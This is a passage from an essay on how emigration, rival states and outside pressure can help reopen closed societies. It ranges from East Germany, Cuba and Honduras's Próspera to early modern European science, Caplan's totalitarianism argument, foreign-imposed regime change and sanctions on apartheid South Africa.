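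These events led Hirschman to revise his theory. Detlef Pollack, a sociologist who had watched the Leipzig demonstrations, pointed out that they contradicted the original model, which treated exit and voice mainly as rivals. Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, agreed that the two had worked together to bring down the regime. The flight through Hungary showed everyone that the state was losing control. It also alarmed people who had been loyal or resigned, and they took to the streets because so many others were leaving.

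The sociologists Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim tested this argument in 2003 by comparing emigration and protest across East German counties. Protest was greater where more people had left, but only up to a point, beyond which further departures went with less protest. Pfaff develops the explanation in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006). Mass departures show people that others share their discontent and give them an occasion to gather, but also break up the networks of friends and colleagues through which they organise.

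A toy calculation shows where the turning point might come. Let x be the share of people who leave, and suppose that each 1% who leave take m% of the local organisers with them. If protest depends on both the alarm that departures cause and the organisers who remain, its size is proportional to

x(1 − mx)

Protest peaks when x, the share of people who have left, equals 1/(2m). If the leavers are a cross-section of the population, m is 1 and protest grows until half the people have gone. If they are ten times as likely as others to be organisers, m is 10 and protest peaks when only 5% have left. A state that chooses who leaves can therefore reach the point where further departures reduce protest much sooner than a state whose people escape through another country's border.

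Pfaff and Kim's comparison can't fully separate the effect of departures on protest from that of local discontent, which would drive both. Repression also varied from place to place. Steinert and Dworschak (2022), in *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization*, found that people protested significantly earlier in counties with high levels of political imprisonment, even after accounting for the number of dissidents under close secret police surveillance. Memories of past arrests may explain part of what looks like the effect of emigration.

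Emigration was also only one of several causes of the revolution. An essay in The New York Review of Books ranks the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev second among the causes and says his influence was stronger in East Germany than elsewhere in Eastern Europe because the country depended heavily on the Soviet Union. Soviet tanks had ended the protests of 1953 but stayed in barracks in 1989. Poland had held partly free elections in June 1989 without any comparable exodus, so a closed society can reopen without one. Mass exit seems to have decided when and how fast East Germany's government fell, once Moscow had stopped supporting it.

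East Germans also had advantages as emigrants that people in hardly any other closed society have had. West Germany treated them as its own citizens, they already spoke the language, and most people in the East could watch West German television.

### Emigrants and politics at home

Studies of other countries compare localities to find out whether emigration caused political change. Karadja and Prawitz (2019), in *Exit, Voice, and Political Change*, looked at Sweden, where well over a million people left for the United States in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Districts that lost many people may have differed from others to begin with, so the study uses the severe frosts of the 1860s, which ruined harvests and set off a first wave of emigration, particularly from places near the main ports. Early emigrants then helped relatives and neighbours follow them for decades. Karadja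 and Prawitz compared places by both frost and distance from a port to try to isolate the emigration that had nothing to do with local politics.

They estimate that emigration substantially increased labour movement membership, strike participation and voting. It also led to higher welfare spending. Uppsala University's *Emigration also affects those who stay behind* suggests that contacts in America gave workers a better bargaining position, so more of them were willing to risk joining a union. Clark, Golder and Golder's game predicts this when E rises above zero.

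The result holds only if frost near a port affected later politics solely through emigration, which economists call the exclusion restriction. Pettersson-Lidbom (2022), in a comment also titled *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, argues that this condition fails, partly because Karadja and Prawitz don't control for migration within Sweden. The same frosts could, for example, have sent farm workers to nearby towns, where unions were recruiting. He also objects to how they measured emigration and to their controls for other differences between districts. If he is right, nobody can tell how much of the political change emigration caused, though the mechanism remains plausible.

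After an economic crisis in the late 1990s, some Moldovan emigrants went to Western Europe and others to Russia. Toman Barsbai, Hillel Rapoport, Andreas Steinmayr and Christoph Trebesch (2017) compared communities by how many people had gone to each destination, controlling for how the communities had voted before the exodus. Support for the ruling Communist Party fell where more people had gone west, including among voters who had never left. Places whose emigrants had gone to Russia showed no such shift. If emigration affected votes only because unhappy voters left or emigrants sent money home, the destination should have mattered much less. This suggests that emigrants in democracies passed on what they saw there.

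Even a small effect could have changed the outcome. The Communists won 60 of 101 seats in April 2009, one short of the number needed to elect the president, and lost their majority in the repeat election in July. But emigrants weren't assigned to countries at random, and communities that already felt drawn to Europe, in ways earlier votes don't capture, might have sent more people there.

In both Sweden and Moldova, emigration seems to have helped people use means of correction they already had. Sweden restricted the vote by income, but it had a parliament, a fairly free press and legal unions. Moldovans could already vote their government out. Neither case, then, shows emigration reopening a closed society.

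### When rulers are glad to see people go

Cuba's Communist government has repeatedly allowed mass emigration when pressure was building. In 1980, after thousands of people crowded into the Peruvian embassy in Havana, Fidel Castro let anyone leave from the port of Mariel, and about 125,000 did within six months. In August 1994 a riot broke out on the Havana seafront, and Castro ordered the coastguard to stop intercepting rafts. More than 30,000 people left that summer. After the largest protests in decades, in July 2021, the government jailed hundreds of demonstrators. Its ally Nicaragua dropped visa requirements for Cubans that November, and over the next two years Cuba lost about a tenth of its population.

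None of these waves ended one-party rule. Castro opened Cuba's exit himself, whereas Hungary had opened East Germany's against the wishes of the government in Berlin, so Cubans had less reason to see the departures as a sign that he was losing control. Many who left also sent dollars home, and the state collected some of that money through its shops. Nobody can know whether Cuba would have opened up politically if its people had been unable to leave, since the police might have suppressed them anyway. But departures from Cuba have not regularly led to reform.

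Governments can also pursue their critics abroad. The American organisation Freedom House recorded 1,219 direct acts of what it calls transnational repression between 2014 and 2024, including assassinations, abductions, detentions and unlawful deportations. 48 governments committed these acts in 103 countries, often with the host government making the arrest or carrying out the deportation. The count covers only publicly known cases and excludes spyware and threats, which are probably far more common.

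A government can silence critics beyond its agents' reach by threatening their relatives at home. The sociologist Dana Moss (2016) interviewed Libyan and Syrian activists in the United States and Britain and found that, before 2011, fear for their relatives had kept many of them from criticising their governments in public. Many spoke out during the Arab uprisings, some because their relatives had already been harmed or had escaped. Going into exile in an open society therefore doesn't guarantee that critics can speak freely.

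These cases suggest that emigration puts pressure on a closed government only if people can leave, another polity admits and protects them, the rulers need them, and news of their lives abroad reaches home. Any of these conditions can fail. By V-Dem's figures, 79% of autocracies restrict their citizens' foreign travel, compared with 4% of democracies. Countries may also refuse refugees even when the danger is obvious. At the Évian conference in July 1938, 32 countries discussed refugees from Nazi Germany, and almost all declined to take many more.

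Two of these conditions also conflict. Rulers who need their people have the strongest reason to lock them in, while rulers who let people leave freely can usually spare them. Exit is therefore most likely to hurt a closed government when another country opens the way out, as Hungary did for East Germans. The number of independent polities matters a great deal here, because if East Germany had bordered only West Germany, one well-guarded frontier would have been enough to keep people in.

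### New exits by design in Honduras

Some people have tried to create more places worth moving to by founding them inside existing countries. Honduras went furthest. In 2011 it passed a law for semi-autonomous regions, inspired by the economist Paul Romer's proposal for charter cities, but its Supreme Court struck the law down in 2012. That December, Congress dismissed four of the judges who had voted against the law. In 2013 Congress approved a revised version, which allowed Zones for Employment and Economic Development (ZEDEs, from their Spanish initials). A zone could have its own taxes, commercial law, courts and police, though Honduran criminal law still applied.

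The best-known zone, Próspera, lies mainly on the Caribbean island of Roatán and belongs to a company registered in the United States. Businesses there can choose among the regulations of various developed countries or propose their own. Residents elect part of the governing council, but the founding company appoints enough members to block decisions. Próspera thus relies much more on exit than on voice, since anyone who dislikes how the company runs it can easily leave. People in the neighbouring village of Crawfish Rock had no choice about having it next door, and many feared it would eventually take their land.

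Xiomara Castro promised to abolish the zones and won the presidency in 2021. In April 2022 Congress voted unanimously to repeal the law. Próspera replied that the law and investment treaties had guaranteed it decades of stable rules. In December 2022 it brought a claim of nearly 11 billion dollars, about two-thirds of Honduras's annual budget, before the World Bank's tribunal for investment disputes. The Supreme Court ruled in September 2024 that the zones had been unconstitutional from the start. Próspera kept operating, and in February 2025 the tribunal rejected Honduras's argument that the company should have gone through the Honduran courts first.

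Próspera therefore adds little to the number of independent polities. It has no army or ally to defend it, and its main protection against the host government is a treaty and the prospect of damages. That protection also applies when a democracy corrects itself. Honduran voters removed the party that created the zones, and their representatives then reversed its policy, as should happen in an open society. Having to pay 11 billion dollars would punish Hondurans heavily for that correction. The same guarantee might be valuable if Honduras became a dictatorship, but a dictator could ignore the tribunal and send in the police.

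Nasry Asfura, whose National Party passed the 2013 law, became president in January 2026. His government has more reason than Castro's to tolerate Próspera or settle the claim, but a change of president doesn't undo the Supreme Court's ruling. Investors who rely on his goodwill also have to worry about the next election, a risk the promise of stable rules was supposed to remove.

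## Did rivalry between states keep Europe open to new ideas?

A charter zone like Próspera depends on its host government to leave it alone. But a writer in early modern Europe who had angered one ruler could often turn to another whom the first didn't control. Many historians think this helps explain why modern science developed in Europe, and their argument is the best-known historical case for having many independent states.

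### Hume on power and authority

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences* (1742), claimed that nothing favours learning more than "a number of neighbouring and independent states, connected together by commerce and policy". One reason he gave is that such states try to outdo each other, but he put more weight on the limits that small territories place on power and authority. In a later essay, *Of the Jealousy of Trade*, he extended the point about rivalry to manufacturing, arguing that emulation among nations keeps industry alive in all of them.

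He used "power" to mean what a ruler can force people to do. A large state becomes a tyranny gradually, because each act of violence falls on one region and the distant majority doesn't notice. Even if every province is discontented, none knows what the others will do, so each is afraid to rebel first. In a small state, news of an injustice spreads at once, and people who often see their prince are less in awe of him.

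Hume used "authority" to mean reputation, which he thought could damage free inquiry as much as a ruler could. States that exchange ideas but envy each other don't accept one another's opinions without examining them, so people in one state tend to challenge an error that is fashionable in another. Hume gives the example of Descartes's philosophy, which the French admired until other nations found its weak points, and adds that Newton's severest critics were foreigners. Newton's theory had faced such a test shortly before Hume wrote. It implied that the Earth is flattened at the poles, while French measurements suggested that it is elongated. In 1736 the French Academy of Sciences sent an expedition to Lapland to find out, and its results supported Newton.

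Being small is enough to limit a state's power, even if the state is a remote island republic. Limiting authority requires several states in contact with each other, and jealousy between them can also break that contact. After Newton and Leibniz quarrelled over who had invented calculus, British mathematicians kept Newton's clumsier notation and fell behind the Continent for about a century.

Hume contrasted Europe with China, a single empire where he thought nobody dared to dispute what Confucius had taught. He exaggerated. In the seventeenth century the scholar Yan Ruoqu argued in detail that parts of a Confucian classic were forgeries, and many of his colleagues came to agree.

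Hume also supplied an argument against his own thesis. In a note he suggests that China, with few dangerous neighbours, let its army become too weak to put down a general revolt, so the emperor had to restrain his officials by law. But China faced frequent attacks from the north, and the Manchus had conquered it only a century before. The reasoning still applies elsewhere. A ruler with dangerous neighbours needs a professional army and can turn it on his own subjects.

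### From Gibbon's refuge to Mokyr's market for ideas

Edward Gibbon added the idea of refuge in the first volume of *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776). He argued that someone who offended a modern tyrant could escape across a border and find safety, a new living and the freedom to complain. The Roman Empire had no such border within easy reach, and Gibbon called it "a safe and dreary prison" for the emperor's enemies. This kind of exit preserves the critic's voice, since people at home may still read what an exile publishes.

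In *The European Miracle* (1981), the economic historian Eric Jones described Europe's system of states as insurance against stagnation. If one government blocked a useful change, another could adopt it, and the first might have to follow or fall behind.

Division also has a drawback for thinkers, because a small state has few readers and patrons. Joel Mokyr's *A Culture of Growth* (2016) explains how Europeans overcame this. Between about 1500 and 1700, scholars in different countries belonged to what they called the Republic of Letters. They wrote to each other, at first mostly in Latin, and judged each other's work by shared standards. A scholar could earn a reputation across the continent, and rulers competed to employ famous scholars. Mokyr calls this a market for ideas. To suppress an idea, rulers had to coordinate with their rivals, and they usually failed.

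Walter Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019) places the turning point a thousand years earlier, when the western Roman Empire fell and nobody managed to rebuild it. Power remained divided among states, and within them among nobles, towns, clergy and assemblies. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) attributes to him the view that fragmentation stopped anyone from shutting innovation down, while military competition pushed rulers to improve their institutions. Scheidel considers the absence of an empire decisive, while Mokyr thinks Europe also needed an audience that crossed its borders.

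### How a second state could rescue an idea

Rivalry between states can defeat a ban only if someone gets the work out of the censor's reach, another ruler tolerates it, and readers obtain copies. Ideally, the first government then sees that its ban is useless and relaxes it.

In 1633 the Roman Inquisition condemned Galileo for defending the view that the Earth moves. It forbade printers to issue his works, old or new, and eventually confined him to his own house near Florence. There he finished *Two New Sciences*, his most important book on physics. A friend in Venice found that the ban applied there too, although the Venetian republic had often defied the pope. The Dutch publisher Louis Elzevir printed the book in Leiden in 1638. Galileo's dedication claimed, implausibly, that it had been printed without his knowledge. By early 1639 booksellers in Rome itself were selling copies.

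Rivalry between states saved Galileo's book, but he remained under house arrest until he died in 1642. His sentence also frightened people outside the pope's power. Descartes, who was living in the Dutch Republic, decided not to publish his treatise on the physical world after he heard about it. Sometimes rival authorities agreed on whom to persecute. In 1553 the theologian Michael Servetus escaped from a Catholic prison in France and went to Protestant Geneva, where the city council had him burned for heresy.

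Eighteenth-century France offers a clear case of a government relaxing its censorship. Dutch and Swiss presses made good money from books that French printers weren't allowed to produce. Malesherbes, who directed the French book trade from 1750 to 1763, argued that strict censorship mostly enriched foreigners. He made wide use of "tacit permissions", which let French printers issue books that the crown would not officially approve, often with a foreign city on the title page. Foreign competition did change a government's behaviour here, as the restoration claim requires, but France was only partly closed to begin with.

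Rival states could also rescue projects that needed money. In the mid-1480s Christopher Columbus asked the king of Portugal to pay for a voyage west to Asia, and the king's experts advised against it. Columbus took the plan to Castile, and his brother tried the English and French courts. Queen Isabella's advisers also rejected it, but she and King Ferdinand agreed to back it in 1492. The experts were right, because Columbus had put Japan at less than a quarter of its true distance from the Canary Islands. He and his crews survived only because they reached the Americas first.

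Having many possible patrons makes good projects hard to block, but it also gives more bad ones a trial. Suppose, for illustration, that each ruler has a 30% chance of backing a sound project and a 10% chance of backing a foolish one, and that rulers decide independently. With ten rulers, the chance that at least one backs the project is 97% if it is sound and 65% if it is foolish. A system of states therefore corrects its errors only if people examine the results and stop funding what failed. Those harmed by a trial may also have no say in it, as the peoples of the Americas had none in 1492.

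### What unified China blocked, and what it invented

Between 1405 and 1433 the admiral Zheng He led seven fleets, the first carrying about 27,000 men, from Ming China to South-East Asia and India. Some went on to Arabia and East Africa. The court then ended the voyages. Jared Diamond, in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), contrasts this with Columbus, who could keep looking for a patron. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) quotes Diamond's general conclusion that in China "a decision by one despot could and repeatedly did halt innovation".

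The Ming court's decision to end Zheng He's voyages is a poor example of blocked innovation. He mostly followed routes that merchants had used for centuries, to display the Yongle emperor's power and bring foreign rulers into the tribute system. The fleets were themselves a product of the central control that later ended them. They were expensive, and the Ming faced a worse danger on land, where the Mongols captured a later emperor in 1449. Giving up the voyages to pay for defence looks more like correcting an error than closing China to new ideas.

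Chinese seafaring didn't end with Zheng He's last voyage in 1433. The Ming dynasty had banned private overseas trade decades before his first voyage, but merchants evaded the ban on a large scale, and the government legalised much of the trade in 1567. The popular story that an official burned Zheng He's records rests on later accounts that disagree with each other. Diamond's contrast still holds in one respect, because a Chinese captain whose plan the court rejected had no other Chinese court to try.

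Censorship is better evidence of what a unified empire could suppress. In the 1770s and 1780s the Qianlong emperor's officials hunted down and destroyed more than 2,000 works, many of them for insulting the Manchus. But an independent neighbour whose scholars read Chinese could preserve a book. Song Yingxing's illustrated survey of Chinese technology, published in 1637, survived in Japan but became so rare in China that for generations few people there could read it. In the 1920s publishers reprinted it from a Japanese edition.

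Unified China was also very inventive at times. Under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127), which ruled most of China proper, Bi Sheng developed movable type, the government issued paper money, and a military manual recorded formulas for gunpowder. This is a serious objection to the view that invention requires political division. The Northern Song did have strong rivals, and paid the Liao empire to its north in silver and silk each year to keep the peace. This gave its rulers reason to value better weapons and higher revenue, but its inventors didn't need a rival court to escape to.

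A government can welcome inventions and still punish criticism. In 1079 Song officials arrested the poet Su Shi over verses that mocked the government's reforms, and the emperor banished him. Su Shi's treatment is better evidence of Song China's capacity to correct itself than the invention of movable type there.

### Why Europe stayed divided

If open-minded societies are better at resisting empire, openness might have caused Europe's division instead of resulting from it. A simulation by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues is some evidence against this, because it produces a divided Europe from geography alone.

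They split the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each 28 km in radius, which is about a day's walk. The simulation starts in 1000 BCE with every hexagon an independent polity. In each five-year step neighbours may fight over a border hexagon, and they fight most often over fertile land. If one polity's territory has total farm productivity Y₁ and its opponent's has Y₂, the first wins the hexagon with probability

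Y₁/(Y₁ + Y₂) × 1/(1 + g)

where g measures how much mountains, heat or cold hinder conquest. On very rugged ground g is about 2, so two equally strong polities each have a one-in-six chance of winning, and two times in three the border stays where it was. Hexagons on the border can also secede, and large states have more trouble holding on to them.

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues ran the simulation 30 times, up to the year 1500. They measured unity by adding up the squares of each state's share of the territory, which gives 1 for a single empire and 0.2 for five equal states. On average, China's score passed 0.5 after about 1,500 years and ended close to 1, while Europe's was still about 0.2 at the end.

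China is more mountainous than Europe, with about a third of China proper above 1,000 metres, compared with 6% of Europe. But the Alps and Pyrenees separate some of Europe's main farming regions from each other, while northern China has one large fertile plain from which a single state can overpower the rest. When Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues removed all obstacles to conquest from their model, Europe still unified, but later than China. When they instead made all land equally fertile, almost nothing changed. The two regions unified at a similar pace only when the researchers made both changes.

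The simulation has no alliances or strategy, and its simplest version wrongly predicts large early states in sub-Saharan Africa, Argentina and the eastern United States. Adjusting for tropical disease and the slow spread of maize brought the results closer to the historical record, but such adjustments are easier to choose when the outcome is already known. The contrast between China and Europe is more convincing because it held under many changes to the assumptions. But the simulation contains no ideas or censors, so it can explain why Europe had many states but not whether having them made Europe open to new ideas.

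Ko and colleagues attribute the same contrast to the direction of invasions. Before 1800 every major invasion of China came from the north, whereas Europe faced attackers from several sides, including Vikings, Arabs and Magyars. In their model a continent is a line of length 1 that enemies may attack at one end or both. An army's strength falls from M at its capital to M − βt² at distance t, and its cost is proportional to M².

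In a simplified version, suppose both ends of the continent need a defence of strength 1, β measures how quickly armies lose strength over distance, and an army's cost is the square of its size, M. An empire ruled from the middle is ½ away from each end, so it needs an army of size 1 + β/4. Two states with capitals in the middle of their own halves are only ¼ away, so each needs 1 + β/16. If β is 4, the empire's army costs 4 units and the two states' armies together cost about 3.1. If β is 1, the empire pays about 1.6 and the two states about 2.3. Division is therefore cheaper against attacks from both sides only when distance weakens armies a great deal, as it did before railways. Against a severe threat from one side, the empire does better because it can spend the whole continent's revenue on that frontier.

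Ko and colleagues found some statistical support for this in Chinese history. China suffered about 2.5 nomadic attacks per decade on average, and each additional attack per decade was associated with a 6.3 to 8.3 percentage point higher long-run probability of unification.

Competition between governments also has drawbacks in their model. Rival rulers arm against each other even when no outsider threatens them. Their armies then protect enough people to prevent a revolution, so the rulers don't need to cut taxes to keep their subjects content, whereas an emperor may have to. Nobody in the model can move away, and competing only for territory gives a ruler a reason to build a stronger army but much less reason to listen to critics.

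Division helps in the model because disasters do less damage. Ko and colleagues count five wars in China before 1750 that each killed more than five million people, and only two in Europe, though such figures are highly speculative. The worst Chinese wars involved the collapse or near-collapse of a whole empire. European wars were more frequent but rarely brought down societies across the continent.

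Frequent war also made European states good at conquest. The economic historian Philip Hoffman attributes this to centuries of military competition and estimates that Europeans had conquered 84% of the globe by 1914. Rivalry kept Europe from becoming one empire, but it destroyed many independent polities on other continents.

### Why division alone was not enough

South-East Asia was even more fragmented than Europe, both in history and in the simulation, but produced nothing comparable to the Scientific Revolution. Its states were mostly small and fragile, and a state can be a refuge only if it is strong enough to refuse a neighbour's demand for a fugitive. Dutch printers could publish Galileo's work because the Dutch Republic had fought off Spain for decades. Language also divided South-East Asian scholars. Monks in Siam studied Pali texts, officials in Vietnam wrote classical Chinese,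 and Muslim scholars in the ports read Arabic and Malay.

According to Ko and colleagues, Europe had 37 states in 600, 61 in 900 and 114 by 1300. If the number of states were enough to keep Europe open to new ideas, its Republic of Letters should have appeared centuries before Galileo. Hume's explanation for the delay is too simple. He wrote that the Catholic Church was "one large state within itself" and allowed only Aristotle's philosophy in the schools, but in 1229 the new university at Toulouse advertised lectures on books by Aristotle that the Church had banned in Paris. Still, popes and councils could pursue a heretic across borders in a way no king could. After 1517 the Reformation ended that power in much of northern Europe, while printing made books cheap and hard to withdraw from circulation.

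Medieval scholars already had a common language and readers in many countries, so a shared culture can't have been sufficient either. The Church gave scholars readers from Lisbon to Kraków, but it also let censors reach the same places. After 1517, scholars kept their shared audience while the authority over it split. Engineers would call the Church before that split a common cause of failure, because it could close many states to an idea at once.

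Similar conditions existed outside Europe. In the eleventh century the philosopher and physician Ibn Sina moved between rival Persian courts, all of which used Arabic for learning. Before 221 BCE, China's warring kingdoms shared a literary culture, and their rulers gave audiences to Confucians, Mohists and other competing schools. Then Qin, among the most regimented of the kingdoms, conquered the rest. According to the historian Sima Qian, its emperor ordered the other schools' books burned. Geography had made it much harder for the Chinese kingdoms than for European states to stay independent.

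Historians chose these few cases already knowing how each one ended. Nobody can rerun European history without printing or the wealth of the Atlantic trade to see whether rivalry would still have mattered. Most plausibly, political division made it hard to suppress an idea everywhere, and contact between the states gave people a use for the ideas that survived. Mokyr's account therefore fits the evidence better than one based on division alone.

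Spain also supports this reading. It had rivals on every side, but in 1559 Philip II forbade his Castilian subjects to study at most foreign universities, and the Inquisition policed imported books. Some books still got through, and Spanish intellectual life continued. But more than two centuries of having freer neighbours didn't end the Inquisition. French occupiers abolished it in 1808, the king restored it when he returned in 1814, and Spain didn't abolish it for good until 1834.

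## Can outsiders reopen a society that has closed?

In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that freer countries did a great deal to weaken twentieth-century dictatorships, mostly just by existing. Outsiders might seem to have had even less chance against these regimes than against the Spanish Inquisition, which controlled its subjects far less closely.

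### Why a dictator's heirs matter

Caplan uses "totalitarian" for governments that try to change human behaviour radically, such as those of Hitler, Stalin and Mao. None of the three fell to a revolt. Hitler lost power because he lost a war, and Caplan thinks that with a less aggressive foreign policy he would have stayed dictator for life. Spain's Francisco Franco, a milder dictator who kept out of the Second World War, ruled until he died in 1975. Stalin and Mao also died in office. Caplan points out that their rule was very secure while they were starving millions of people, and that reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good. He concludes that the Soviet and Chinese systems changed because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain them, although they could have continued to do so.

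Such a regime is therefore weakest during succession. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to replace Stalin, released most of the slave labourers. The men who removed him stopped public discussion of Stalin's crimes but did not bring back mass killing. By 1985 the party had few reliable veterans of the Stalin years left, and it appointed the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev as leader. In China, Deng Xiaoping came to power soon after Mao died and largely dropped Maoism from daily life.

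According to Caplan, the heirs lost faith mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials were especially likely to have seen this for themselves. A regime can protect its future leaders' faith by cutting off contact with the outside world, as Albania and North Korea did, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas and falls behind. Eventually its rivals may be able to remove it at little risk. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma. It would disappear if there were no freer countries to fall behind, and would be mild in a world of three or four equally stagnant tyrannies. Each additional independent country might liberalise and make the others look bad.

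Caplan adds in a footnote that ordinary authoritarian governments hardly face this dilemma. Many provide a reasonable standard of living, so their officials can travel without losing much faith. This limits how far his argument supports the restoration claim, since most closed societies today resemble these governments more than they resemble Stalin's Soviet Union.

### What Caplan's probabilities mean

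Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease, and rises to 25% if it drops to one. If genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, he puts the risk at 3% if parents are free to use it as they like and 10% if governments regulate it extensively. He acknowledges that these figures involve guesswork. He used no model or data set, and gives numbers because they make disagreements clearer.

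Most of the gap between 0.1% and 25% follows from definitions, because a world government can hardly arise while the number of independent countries stays the same. The gap is therefore a poor measure of how much protection many countries provide. The 25% is more informative, because it is Caplan's estimate of how likely a single world state would be to end in lasting tyranny.

His figures also conflict with his remark that world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If the chance of a single state were even 50%, that alone would add 12.5 percentage points to the risk, more than twice his total of 5%. For his total to hold, the chance can be no more than about 20%. He may have meant looser unions whose members would still count as countries.

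In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours considers the risk much lower than 5%, arguing that most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would not be truly perpetual. But Caplan's estimate is for a regime that lasts a thousand years or more, so they disagree partly because they are estimating different things.

### Defeat and occupation

West Germany and Japan are the best-known cases of outsiders opening a closed society by force. In February 1946 American officials drafted a new constitution for Japan in about a week, and the Japanese have never amended it. In western Germany the occupiers let German politicians write the constitution, subject to Allied approval. Voters in both countries have since dismissed governments without bloodshed, as Popper's test requires.

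The same victory also led to closed societies elsewhere. The Soviet army did most of the fighting against Germany, and Stalin then imposed communist governments on much of Eastern Europe. East and West Germans had the same industrial past and had voted in the same elections before 1933, so the two states differed after the war mainly because different powers had occupied them. But occupation by an open society doesn't always produce another one. American forces governed southern Korea from 1945 to 1948, and South Koreans then lived under authoritarian rulers for most of the next four decades.

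Monten and Downes (2013), in *Forced to Be Free?*, examined seventy twentieth-century cases to find out which of these outcomes was typical. They counted a case as foreign-imposed regime change if one government forcibly removed another state's leader and that state remained formally sovereign. Governments don't choose their targets at random, so a before-and-after comparison could mislead. They compared the targets instead with similar countries that had not experienced regime change.

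On average, the targets of foreign-imposed regime change became hardly more democratic than similar countries. Downes and Monten add in their summary of the research, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, that interventions by democracies did no better than those by authoritarian states. One reason is that democracies have often replaced a leader without building new institutions. American-backed coups brought the Shah to full power in Iran in 1953 and Augusto Pinochet to power in Chile in 1973, and both men ruled as dictators.

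Interventions were more likely to produce democracy when the occupier sponsored elections or other new institutions in a country that was already industrialised and fairly homogeneous and had governed itself democratically before. West Germany and Japan were industrialised and homogeneous, and both had some experience of elected government. The countries that are easiest to invade tend to be poor and divided, as Afghanistan and Iraq were, and such countries are the least likely to become democracies afterwards.

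Interventions also succeeded when they restored an earlier democracy, as in France, Belgium and the Netherlands after the German occupation. Downes and Monten give these cases little weight because they don't show that outsiders can create democracy where there was none. But these cases are the best available evidence that outsiders can restore it. Britain and the United States stayed open while their neighbours and allies were closed, then helped to reopen them. The occupation had lasted only four or five years, so the old parties and officials were still there to resume work. Reopening a society is probably much harder after it has been closed for seventy years.

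In *Article Review 26*, the political scientist Mark Peceny (2014) questions how firm the main result is. He points out that efforts to build democratic institutions had a strong positive relationship with democracy across all 6,618 cases in the data. In the comparison with similar countries, the relationship was significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce one that strong up to a tenth of the time. He agrees that this comparison deserves more weight. But the study's definition leaves out foreign military interventions to settle civil wars, as in Bosnia, and American pressure on allied governments such as El Salvador's, some of which did lead to democracy. It also leaves out failed attempts to overthrow a government, so a broader definition might not change the result. In *Replication data for*, a published exchange with Downes and Monten, Nomikos reclassified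 some of their cases as foreign-imposed democratisation, which suggests that much depends on how cases are coded.

Success rates look low even without a comparison group. Carnegie Endowment (2003) counted 18 American military attempts to impose democracy, five of which produced a lasting democracy. Failure can also leave people worse off than under the old regime. *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, Bunk's extract from an essay by Downes, reports that more than 40% of states that underwent foreign-imposed regime change had a civil war within ten years. Some of these states would have had a civil war anyway, since unstable countries attract intervention. But Downes (2023) drew on two centuries of cases in *Catastrophic Success* and still concluded that regime change makes civil war more likely.

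Outside powers are still tempted to remove only the leader because it takes little effort. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his vice-president took over with the governing party still in place. Past cases of this kind give little reason to expect democracy to follow.

### Did comparison bring down the Soviet Union?

The careers of the Soviet reformers fit Caplan's account well. Gorbachev travelled in Western Europe in the 1970s and later recalled wondering why people there lived better than Soviet citizens. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev had studied in New York and spent ten years as ambassador to Canada, where the two men talked frankly about Soviet failures when Gorbachev visited in 1983. Economic and military rivalry added to the pressure for reform. The Soviet Union was spending a much larger share of its income on arms than the United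 States was, and it was falling behind in computing.

But Soviet officials had been able to make the same comparison for decades. Andrei Gromyko was ambassador in Washington during the Second World War and served every Soviet leader from Stalin to Gorbachev without becoming a liberal. He even proposed Gorbachev as leader, apparently without knowing what Gorbachev would do. Caplan himself thinks the Soviet Union could have survived if the Politburo had considered only hard-liners. Comparing their country with the West made some of the elite sceptical, and one of them came to power by luck.

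Gorbachev also wanted to repair the Soviet system, not abolish it, but people inside the country used the freedoms he allowed to demand far more. In *Peaceful Regime Change*, a reply to Downes, the political scientist Mary Kaldor argues more generally that regimes rarely change from purely outside or purely inside causes. It is therefore hard to say how much of the Soviet collapse outsiders caused. Studying Poland, Hungary and the rest separately doesn't help much, because the collapses were so closely connected that Caplan treats the whole Soviet bloc as a single observation.

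China's leaders made a similar comparison but reached a different conclusion. Deng visited Japan, Singapore and the United States in 1978 and 1979 and was impressed by their industry. He opened the economy to foreign trade and investment, but in June 1989 the army killed protesters who also wanted political change. Since then, Chinese officials have studied the Soviet collapse as a warning. Rulers can learn from other countries how to become richer and how to avoid Gorbachev's mistakes.

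### Sanctions on South Africa and ties to the West

South Africa under apartheid had elections, courts and a critical press for its white minority, but the black majority had no vote in national elections. The United Nations imposed an arms embargo in 1977. In 1985, during an uprising in the black townships, Chase Manhattan and other foreign banks refused to renew short-term loans, and the government suspended repayment of much of its debt. The US Congress passed broad sanctions in 1986 over President Reagan's veto. In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk legalised the African National Congress and released Nelson Mandela, and in 1994 adults of all races voted.

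Sanctions preceded the end of apartheid, but so did strikes and protests that made South Africa very hard to govern. The fall of communism in Eastern Europe then weakened the ANC's foreign backers and made white voters less afraid of a communist takeover. The economist Philip Levy argued in 1999 that trade sanctions did fairly little economic damage and that these other causes mattered more. Even the banks' withdrawal was partly a response to the uprising, since lenders dislike turmoil. Black South Africans' protests thus helped drive out foreign capital, which put further pressure on the government.

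Isolation probably influenced white South African opinion. In a referendum in March 1992, 69% of white voters supported negotiations to end minority rule. Campaigners had warned that a No vote would bring the boycotts back, and the national cricket team was then playing in its first World Cup. Whites had a lot to lose because they were used to trading, travelling and playing sport with Western countries. A government that has already cut those ties has less to lose, and sanctions may even help it keep foreign ideas out.

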